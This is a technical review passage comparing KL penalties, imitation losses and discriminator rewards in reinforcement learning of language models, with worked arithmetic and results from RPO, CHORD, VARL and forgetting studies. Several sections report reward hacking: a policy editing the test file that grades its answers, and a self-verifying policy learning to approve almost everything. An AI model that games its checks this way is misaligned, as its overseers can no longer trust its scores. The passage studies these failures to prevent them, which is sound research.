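A KL penalty and an imitation loss both restrain the policy, but they average over different outputs. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so it increases very little when the policy stops producing an output that the reference model produces often. The imitation loss averages over the examples being imitated, and it grows without limit as the probability of any example approaches zero.

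In the invented claim-splitting example from the first section, the reference model writes coarse splits with probability 0.2. Even if the policy writes only coarse splits, its KL divergence from the reference model is just log(1/0.2), or 1.61. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty is only about 0.03, while the mean score rises by 0.105.

Now replace the penalty with an imitation term, γ · log π(fine), for examples that are all fine splits. The verifier scores fine splits 0.80 and coarse ones 0.95, so if the policy writes fine splits with probability f and coarse splits otherwise, the objective is

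0.95 − 0.15f + γ · log f

The training objective is highest at f = γ/0.15, where f is the probability of fine splits and 0.15 is the score gap. With γ = 0.02, this probability is 13%, about a hundred times the 0.14% under a KL penalty with β = 0.02. If the score gap doubles to 0.30, the probability halves to 6.7% with the imitation loss but falls below one in a million with the KL penalty.

However, the imitation loss preserves only behaviour that appears in the examples. Medium splits fall to zero in this calculation, whereas the KL penalty leaves them at 1%. For an input with no examples, the policy has to generalise from inputs that have them. Coverage may also explain the InstructGPT result, since the KL penalty applied only to the kinds of prompt used in reinforcement learning, while the pretraining text covered far more kinds of language.

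### A pessimistic reward function

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the imitation loss from a worst-case argument. They consider a fixed dataset of people's choices between pairs of responses, and assume that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' true rewards. Many reward functions may fit such a dataset about equally well, yet disagree widely about responses outside it. A policy that maximises one of these functions can produce responses whose reward is badly overestimated.

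Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best when the reward function is as unfavourable to it as the data allow. They define

F(π, r) = η · [r(π) − r(b) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r)

where r(π) is the average reward of the policy's responses, r(b) is the average reward of a set of baseline responses, and L(r) measures how badly r fits people's choices. The weight η controls the pessimism. For each policy, they take the reward function that makes F smallest, then choose the policy for which this smallest value is largest.

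Lowering the score that r gives a response people preferred makes r fit the data worse, so the data limit how low r can score it. There is no such limit for a response missing from the data, so the policy does better by avoiding it. The formula subtracts a baseline because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

This problem looks hard to compute, but it reduces to a simple loss:

1. **Swap the order.** If the set of candidate reward functions meets certain conditions, one can choose the reward function first and then the best policy for it, with the same result.
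2. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed r, the best policy is given by the exponential formula from the first section, π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Its average reward minus the KL cost is β · log Z, which leaves η · [β · log Z − r(b)] + L(r) to minimise.
3. **Express the reward through the policy.** Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z.
4. **Substitute.** The log Z terms cancel in the brackets. They also cancel in L, which depends only on differences in reward.

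After dropping a constant, the loss is

ηβ · average of [−log π(baseline response)] + L(β · log[π/π₀])

The first term is the SFT loss on the baseline responses, and the second is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline, so in practice they add an SFT loss on those responses to the DPO loss. They call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

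### Three responses and one comparison

The paper uses a small example to show what the extra term does. The example has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain only one comparison, in which A was preferred to B.

| | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One solution of DPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
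| Solution of RPO | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the expected true reward under each row's probabilities. Because the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the DPO loss is log(1 + (π(B)/π(A))^β). It reaches its minimum whenever B has probability zero and A has any positive probability. The remaining probability can go to C, the worst response, because the data include no comparisons with C. In the solution shown, this makes the policy worse than the reference model. RPO also minimises −log π(A), which moves all the probability to A.

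DPO already contains a KL penalty, with weight β, but changing β would not remove these bad solutions. Liu and colleagues explain that, for each pair, β only scales the DPO gradient, while the imitation loss also changes its direction. DPO can reduce its loss while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster. The imitation term counters this by pushing up the probability of the preferred response.

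The example works so well partly because the preferred response is also the best one. If the only comparison were between B and C, and B won, RPO would put all its probability on B, for a true reward of 0.5, below the reference model's 0.675. An imitation loss can keep a policy away from unseen responses, including good ones as well as bad.

### Coverage, data and new prompts

The theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy that the data cover well enough. To measure coverage, Liu and colleagues consider every candidate reward function and divide two errors:

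C = largest value of [average error on the other policy's responses relative to the baseline] / [root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data]

If this is negative, they set C to zero. A finite C means that a reward function that is almost right about the data can't be badly wrong about the other policy. In the example, a policy that always writes the response A has C = 0, because A is also the baseline. A policy that always writes the response C is not covered, since a reward function can fit the single comparison perfectly and still be wrong about that response. The data need to cover only the policy used for comparison, not everything the model could write.

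With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true reward falls short of the other policy's by at most

[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(other policy ‖ π₀)] / (4√N)

Here rewards lie between 0 and R, N is the number of comparisons, and ι grows slowly with the number of distinguishable reward functions and with the required confidence. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. The theorem sets both β and η in proportion to 1/√N, so the imitation weight, ηβ, shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

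The bound is useful for its form rather than its numerical value. If rewards range from 0 to 5, no policy can fall short by more than 5, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below that. Even with C = 1, ι = 1 and no KL cost, this takes about 30 million comparisons, while Liu and colleagues' larger dataset has about 60,000 prompts.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in testing and in training. If a test prompt never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many of the out-of-domain tests in earlier sections, where the topic or source was new. To check that their test prompts resembled the training prompts, they reduced 1,536-dimensional text embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. Two sets of prompts could overlap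 in such a plot and still differ in many ways.

The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions. Swapping the order of the two choices requires a further condition. This condition holds for linear reward models, for example, but is hard to establish for neural networks.

More importantly for training against a learned verifier, the proof applies to a fixed set of preferences, and the protection it establishes comes from choosing the reward function pessimistically. A frozen verifier supplies only one reward function, so if it overrates coarse splits, there is no more pessimistic one to choose. The policy also keeps sampling new outputs, which the verifier's training data may not cover. An SFT loss may still help here, as the earlier arithmetic suggests, but the theorem does not show that it will. Liu and colleagues leave even the case where developers keep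 collecting new preferences to future work.

Their experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma.

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other method, in-domain (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length (%) | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

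RPO scores highest on every measure, including the two benchmarks with prompts from other sources, but the differences are small. The in-domain comparison has 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, and GPT-4 judged all three tests. The preferred responses also stayed more likely during training with RPO than with DPO. The added term directly rewards that likelihood, so this result confirms that the term works as designed, but not that the answers are better.

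### CHORD: imitation during reinforcement learning

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, put the SFT loss into online training. Their method, CHORD, minimises

(1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · SFT loss

with no KL penalty. Setting μ to 1 and later to 0 would give an ordinary warm start.

For mathematics, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the examples were 5,000 solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 writes very differently from Qwen, and its solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for Qwen's. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on the examples with SFT alone, its accuracy fell at first, recovered as it adopted the new style, and then declined as it overfitted.

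Keeping μ constant during reinforcement learning did not solve this problem. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 hurt performance, and a weight of 0.02 gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a constant weight keeps pulling the policy toward two incompatible ways of reasoning. They propose two alternatives:

- CHORD-μ lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, then holds it there.
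- CHORD-φ keeps μ constant, at 0.1 for instance, but multiplies the loss on each example token by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's current probability for that token.

The token weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. The policy therefore learns mostly from tokens to which it assigns intermediate probability, and little from those it was already very likely or very unlikely to produce.

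| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

All entries are percentages correct. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and the tool-use column comes from separate runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both versions of CHORD beat the warm start on every mathematics test and on tool use, though some margins are only about one percentage point.

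MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to engineering, is the out-of-domain test for the mathematics runs. CHORD-μ did worse on it than reinforcement learning alone, scoring 6 points higher on mathematics questions but 13 lower on psychology and 15 lower on biology. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT can make a model forget other skills, but imitation cannot fully explain the result, because the warm start scored 51.3. CHORD-φ did best, which suggests that how a policy imitates matters more for transfer than whether it imitates. These are single runs, however, and part of the large rise from 24.7 may come from learning the required answer format.

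Zhang and colleagues report little about diversity beyond the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Adding the examples without token weights made entropy jump. Weighting each token by its probability p alone made entropy collapse, because this reinforced tokens that were already likely. Weighting by p(1 − p) avoided both problems. Higher entropy does not necessarily mean more kinds of solution, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether the range of solutions narrowed.

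Response length shows more clearly how much of the expert's style each policy picked up. On mathematics, answers averaged 1,423 tokens after reinforcement learning alone, 2,444 with CHORD-φ and 6,081 with CHORD-μ, which is almost the same as the expert's average. In a tool-use experiment, Zhang and colleagues took examples from Qwen2.5-72B, a weaker expert whose style was closer to the policy's. CHORD-μ's score rose from 77.6 to 78.1, and the warm start's rose from 76.1 to 77.7. An example's similarity to the policy's own writing can therefore matter as much as its quality.

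### Imitation when the reward is wrong

Fixed rules supplied the main rewards for mathematics and tool use, so those runs show little about over-optimising a learned verifier. Zhang and colleagues also trained on medical questions, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Test scores rose from 67.5 to 76.8 with reinforcement learning alone, to 80.6 with CHORD-μ and to 81.3 with CHORD-φ.

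Answers also became much longer, averaging 1,395 in length for CHORD-μ and 1,128 for CHORD-φ, compared with 685 for reinforcement learning alone. The expert's answers averaged only 550, so the policies were not simply copying its length. The extra text may have been useful, or the judge may have favoured long answers. The paper names only one judge, and we can't tell which explanation is right without scores from another.

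Both versions of CHORD also weaken imitation, which could matter when the reward is faulty. CHORD-μ removes most of the imitation within 200 steps, but the policies of Huang and colleagues began exploiting their verifier on mathematics questions only after at least 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting the imitation weight μ to a threshold τ minus the average reward, or to zero once the reward exceeded τ. On tool use, this scored 78.1 with τ = 0.5 but 75.6 with τ = 0.7. With a learned verifier, this rule would turn imitation off just as the policy found a way to inflate its score.

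CHORD-φ has a different weakness: it would do little to bring back fine splits if training against the verifier had already made them rare. An ordinary imitation loss has the strongest effect on examples that the policy has almost stopped producing, which protected the fine splits in the earlier calculation. With CHORD-φ's p(1 − p) weight, a token whose probability has fallen to 0.001 counts only about a thousandth as much as in ordinary SFT.

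Putting more weight on improbable tokens is not an easy remedy. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a weighting called focal loss, and AMC accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone under the same conditions. Their examples were in a very different style from the policy's. With examples closer to the policy's style, a stronger imitation loss might not do the same damage, which would be worth testing on the claim splitter.

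### A discriminator instead of an imitation loss

An SFT loss asks the policy to reproduce particular texts token by token, even when only their general character matters. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead train a *discriminator*, a model that estimates whether an output is a demonstration or came from the policy. Their method, called VARL, uses the reward

reward = V · D

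where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. Both the policy and the discriminator keep learning throughout training.

If ρ is how often a feature appears in demonstrations and π is how often it appears in the policy's outputs, the ideal discriminator gives

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

In a story-writing experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of the stories from a policy trained only on a judge's verdicts. If the policy's share were exactly half, an ideal discriminator that looked only at tone would give an ominous story a reward of 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, and any other story 0.90/1.40, or 0.64. The reward for ominous stories rises as the policy writes fewer of them, and both kinds earn 0.5 once the policy matches the human proportions. Any feature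 that the policy overuses therefore earns less reward, which directly counters narrowing.

Damani and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to repair faulty programs, and unit tests checked the results. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with the verifier alone. The verifier-only policy tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as those of human programmers. SFT and training with the discriminator alone also produced small edits, but they hardly improved accuracy.

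In the story-writing task, the learned verifier was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compared each story by a Llama-3.1-8B policy with a human one. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, made the final comparison. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Verifier-only training did marginally better, so by the stronger judge's standards, that policy had not over-optimised its reward. But when GPT-5.5 sorted 200 stories by 15 features, such as genre and pacing, the verifier-only stories were the least varied and the furthest from the human ones. About 30% of them were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

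VARL's stories were much more varied and closer to the human distribution. This test somewhat favours VARL, because its discriminator was given summaries describing tone, plot and descriptive style, which are also among the 15 features. All three tasks used held-out items from the same source as the training data, so the results do not show whether the extra variety helps on out-of-domain data.

### Cheating, KL penalties and the form of the reward

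In the third task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could easily cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. After SFT on these demonstrations, the model learned to edit the test file when it was trained with the verifier alone. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, almost as high as the accuracy from training with a test that the model could not edit.

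Damani and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to verifier-only training after the warm start. With coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time, compared with 1% for VARL. In story writing, stronger penalties kept the policy closer to human stories but lowered its win rate, and no penalty kept it as close as VARL did.

They attribute the failure to the penalty's focus on tokens, since a cheating answer can reuse most of the SFT model's usual text. The exponential formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that the penalty was far too weak. On a puzzle that the policy cannot solve, cheating scores 1 and an honest attempt scores 0. At β = 0.01, the strongest penalty they tried, this gap multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(100). A larger coefficient might have worked, but it might also have kept the policy from learning to solve the puzzles.

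VARL cheated less often than the demonstrations, which is surprising because a policy that matched them perfectly would cheat about 10% of the time. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell almost to zero. The discriminator's training data include a sample of the policy's earlier outputs, so examples from that period may have kept training it to treat cheating as a sign that an output came from the policy.

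The result also depended on multiplying the two rewards rather than adding them. Suppose an honest attempt passes the test 20% of the time and gets 0.5 from the discriminator, while cheating always passes but gets 0. The average reward is then 0.7 for the honest attempt and 1 for cheating if the rewards are added, but 0.1 and 0 if they are multiplied. In the experiment, adding the rewards gave much worse results on the number puzzles but made little difference to program repair. Magomere and colleagues add their checklist and verifier rewards, so a coarse split that fails the checklist still earns the full verifier reward, which it would lose if the two were multiplied.

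The discriminator is also a learned verifier, so the policy could exploit it too. Frequent retraining makes this harder, as it did for the mathematics verifier of Hong and colleagues, but Damani and colleagues report that instability remains a problem. The choice of input also matters. When the discriminator's input was complete stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, which made the policy's stories swing between long and short and lowered the verifier reward. For claim splitting, a discriminator given only the number and length of subclaims could discourage coarse splits without forcing the policy to copy the teacher's wording, though the policy would still need a separate reward for coverage.

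## Which narrows a model more, reinforcement learning or imitation?

The answer depends on what counts as narrowing. Models that imitate another model's text tend to lose more of their skills in other subjects, while reinforcement learning more often reduces the range of problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. Both patterns have exceptions, and most of the experiments graded answers with a program rather than a learned verifier. In the clearest comparison that used a learned verifier, reinforcement learning narrowed the model less.

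### Instruction following with a learned verifier

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B model on prompts with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight items. A 20-billion-parameter verifier judged each item separately, and the reward was the share of items it marked as met. The researchers ran GRPO for 500 steps without a KL penalty. For comparison, they used SFT to train the same model on outputs from a 120-billion-parameter model.

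| Training | IFEval (instructions) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| SFT on the larger model's outputs | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, learned verifier | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed rules | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

IFEval is graded by fixed rules, so the gain there does not depend on the learned verifier's scores. The mathematics results are stronger evidence against SFT, because the six-point gap between the two methods on MATH500 is nearly three standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, while the 2.3-point gap on IFEval is about one.

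Reinforcement learning beat SFT only with a well-designed reward. When the same verifier gave one verdict on the whole response, the IFEval score was 80.8, slightly below that of SFT. After 200 steps, the score was 75.1 with checklists written by Command R7B and 82.4 with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. In another run, the policy served as its own verifier, with no safeguards. It learned to approve almost everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1 within 400 steps.

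### Why learning from its own outputs can change a model less

Dash and colleagues suggest that SFT harmed performance in mathematics because it forces a model to match particular outputs, while reinforcement learning only shifts it toward outputs with higher rewards. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) developed this idea in detail. Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from outputs it has just produced. When a task has several correct answers, this training favours the ones the model already tends to give.

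Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network that sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for an even digit it answers "4" with probability 0.40, "8" with probability 0.10 and an odd digit otherwise. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest raises "4" to 0.80 and "8" to 0.20, at a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the original network. A network that learns to imitate examples that always answer "8" is just as accurate, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest divergence from the original.

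The digit experiment measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had also learned to classify. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. This divergence averages over the original network's outputs, but averaging over the trained network's outputs predicted forgetting almost as well. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the curve explained 71% of the variation.

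The training examples mattered more than the algorithm. When the researchers gave the small network the correct labels closest to its original behaviour, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

*Retaining by Doing* compares the two methods on larger models and uses programs to check the answers. The SFT examples were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each loss below is the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training task, so a negative loss is a small improvement.

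| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

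Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. SFT caused less forgetting with a lower learning rate, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the training task. Collecting new examples from the model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on the original model's own correct answers caused far more forgetting than GRPO. The KL explanation does not easily account for this, because *RL's Razor* proves that those answers form the successful distribution closest to the original model, so imitating them should cause little forgetting. The model may have overfitted a limited set of samples and moved well beyond the distribution they came from. *Retaining by Doing* also reports that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. In a small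 test in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model's outputs almost equally far by another measure of distance, but one run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

A model can also narrow on the training task even if its KL divergence from the starting model is small. If a verifier accepts only coarse splits of a claim, even the policy closest to the starting model that satisfies the verifier will never split claims finely.

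### How much variety each stage removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

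| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT removed more variety than any other stage in both versions that used it. The Think version imitated reasoning from only two teachers. The Instruct version started from the Think model after its SFT stage and regained some variety by training on examples from more sources, which suggests that narrow data caused much of the loss. Starting from a model that had already lost variety may also have affected the result.

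RL-Zero, which skipped SFT, kept nearly all its variety partly because it had changed so little. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the RL-Zero models solved 49% to 61% of problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Some of the variety that the other versions lost consisted of wrong answers. Reinforcement learning could also narrow a model sharply on a particular task, as on GSM8K, where the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's variety during this stage.

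*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern. It counts distinct reasoning paths and finds that reinforcement learning removed many incorrect paths but also some correct ones, while SFT added correct paths and kept many incorrect ones. The two results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before comparing answers, and SFT can teach a model new ways to solve a problem while making its final answers more alike.

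### What reinforcement learning adds after SFT

Developers often compare a fully trained model with the original one, so they credit reinforcement learning with gains that came from SFT. Sagtani and Garg (2026) separated the two effects in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They built 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model had to diagnose a failed training job from its settings and logs. A program graded the answers and gave partial credit. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 1,200 perfect answers, then trained it with GRPO for 60 steps.

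| Training | In-domain score (%) | Out-of-domain score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Sagtani and Garg's main test used only the task types where they expected reinforcement learning to help. GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points in-domain (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points out-of-domain (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). Only the out-of-domain interval excludes zero, but the two overlap too much to show that the benefit was larger out-of-domain. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test tasks, not variation between training runs, because each type of training was run once.

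SFT may have left GRPO with little to learn from. On 95 of the 160 in-domain tasks that the SFT model had not mastered, its three sampled answers all got the same score, which gives GRPO no learning signal. GRPO training was also short. Its 60 steps of 16 prompts covered 960 prompts, less than one pass through the 1,200 training tasks.

With a learned verifier, developers should still compare the final model with the SFT model, not with the original, and equal scores within a group still give no signal. The apparent safety of the GRPO stage is less likely to carry over. GRPO did no harm on tasks the model had already mastered during SFT, but there the program gave equally good answers equal scores. A learned verifier may score them slightly differently because of their wording or length, and GRPO would then reinforce that preference. Magomere and colleagues' claim splitter is a limited comparison.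 Adding the verifier reward after SFT barely changed its in-domain score but reduced the number of subclaims.

### Reinforcement learning can select a behaviour that fails elsewhere

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case in which reinforcement learning destroys performance outside the training data. They used SFT to teach Google's small Gemma 3 1B model two ways of responding to multiple-choice science questions. As "Alice", the model answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. As "Bob", it does the reverse. After SFT, it used each name about half the time.

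Reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, with rewards for correct answers, then led the model to respond almost always as Alice. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. The original model had scored 65%, so reinforcement learning mainly selected a behaviour and taught little new science.

A simplified model shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability of behaviour i, rᵢ its average reward on the training questions, and r̄ the average reward over all behaviours. If training adjusts only these probabilities through a softmax, the underlying score for each behaviour changes at the rate

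wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and earn rewards of 0.6 and 0 on A. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not include performance on B, so Bob can disappear even if he does well on B.

The two-behaviour result held across five random seeds. Accuracy outside the training data also fell to zero with three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. In a version with six labels and 20 behaviours, training on three labels raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and reduced it to zero on the other three.

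SFT had created the problem, though, by tying success on one label to refusal on the other. None of the examples showed the same character answering both kinds of question, so reinforcement learning had no such behaviour to select. The experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

A milder version of this may have happened to the claim splitter. If an untrained model has a general tendency to split coarsely or finely, rewarding coarse splits of biographies could strengthen that tendency on every topic. This account fits the results with the dense verifier reward, where the splitter wrote fewer subclaims on FELM as well as on biographies. However, the fall in FELM accuracy was within sampling error.

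### Which solutions a model can still reach

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found a less artificial version of this effect. They trained two Qwen models by reinforcement learning, either on mathematics or on instructions with strict requirements, and tested each on the other task. Programs checked the answers to both. For every test prompt, they measured the average success rate and whether any of 32 attempts succeeded. Training on mathematics changed the instruction-following results as follows:

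| Model and test | Single-attempt success (points) | At least one success in 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

The models became more reliable on average, but there were fewer prompts they could satisfy at all. On many prompts where they had sometimes succeeded, either every attempt now succeeded or every attempt failed, so those prompts would provide no learning signal in a later round of GRPO.

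Training on instructions did more obvious harm to the models' mathematics. They increasingly began with an answer instead of working through the problem, and solved fewer competition problems at every number of attempts tested. They still had the ability, however. When Wei and colleagues forced the trained models to begin with step-by-step working, without changing any weights, the models solved more problems in 32 attempts. Training had changed the models' word choices most at the first token.

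Imitation delayed the shift to answering directly but did not prevent it. Wei and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a brief SFT stage on correct mathematics solutions with step-by-step openings, drawn from a set of only 50 responses, before training it on instructions. After 70 steps of that training, it gave a direct answer first on only 3% of the competition problems. By step 100, it always did so, as did every comparison model. A more intensive SFT stage on the same examples delayed the shift less. In runs that trained on mathematics first and instructions second, a strong KL penalty largely preserved mathematics performance but gave the smallest gains on instructions.

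One experiment also challenges the on-policy explanation of forgetting. A new copy of the base model wrote its own responses and learned to match the token probabilities of a teacher model that had finished instruction training. Its average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 34% to 9%. A teacher from an early stage of instruction training did not cause such a drop. On-policy training therefore preserves other skills only if the training signal does not work against them.

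Each of these configurations was trained only once, so the exact timing may vary. But the rewards came from accurate programs, so a faulty learned verifier can't be the cause.

### When reinforcement learning needs imitation first

Imitation can also determine whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything useful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with poor reward signals. They used only eight problems, corrupted up to 90% of the reference answers, or rewarded agreement with the model's most common answer. None of these setups used a separate trained verifier, but the last two can reward wrong answers, which is also the central weakness of a learned verifier.

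Trained on eight mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. But by the time each model reached its maximum, accuracy on an out-of-domain science test had risen by only 3.9 points for Llama, compared with 10.5 for Qwen. Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, but its written reasoning supported its correct answers less often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised answers, and that variety is informative only among responses whose reasoning supports the answer.

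They then fine-tuned Llama on 43,500 mathematics prompts before reinforcement learning, using targets that either included detailed reasoning or gave only the final solution. After SFT with reasoning, reinforcement learning on eight problems and with majority voting produced substantial gains. After SFT on solutions alone it did not, even when the model had first been further pretrained on 52 billion tokens of mathematics text. When 70% of the reference answers were wrong, SFT with reasoning worked only if that pretraining came first. Further pretraining followed by SFT with reasoning did best in all three settings, both in mathematics and on the out-of-domain science test.

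Rahman and colleagues call SFT on reasoning necessary, but this applies to their Llama model. Several Qwen models improved on mathematics and science without it. The examples with reasoning were also about four times as long, in tokens, as those without, which may have contributed to the benefit. Even so, the result shows that imitation, besides restraining reinforcement learning, can supply the behaviour that reinforcement learning then strengthens.

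### What could reconcile the results

The source of the examples explains part of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After imitating them, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, an out-of-domain science test. Dash and colleagues got their poor SFT result with a teacher from a different model family. Sagtani and Garg used perfect answers to the exact tasks they were testing, which gave SFT a strong advantage.

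The variety of the examples matters as well as their origin. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected equally large sets of correct solutions with either similar or varied steps. They tested 7-billion-parameter Olmo models on task types absent from SFT, after the same reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within eight attempts was 16.9 points higher for the model that had imitated the varied set than for the one that had imitated the similar set. Even when a single teacher wrote all the solutions, variety raised mathematics scores by 3.4 to 6.2 points. An SFT warm start can therefore widen what reinforcement learning finds, which may explain why SFT looks restrictive in some studies and helpful in others.

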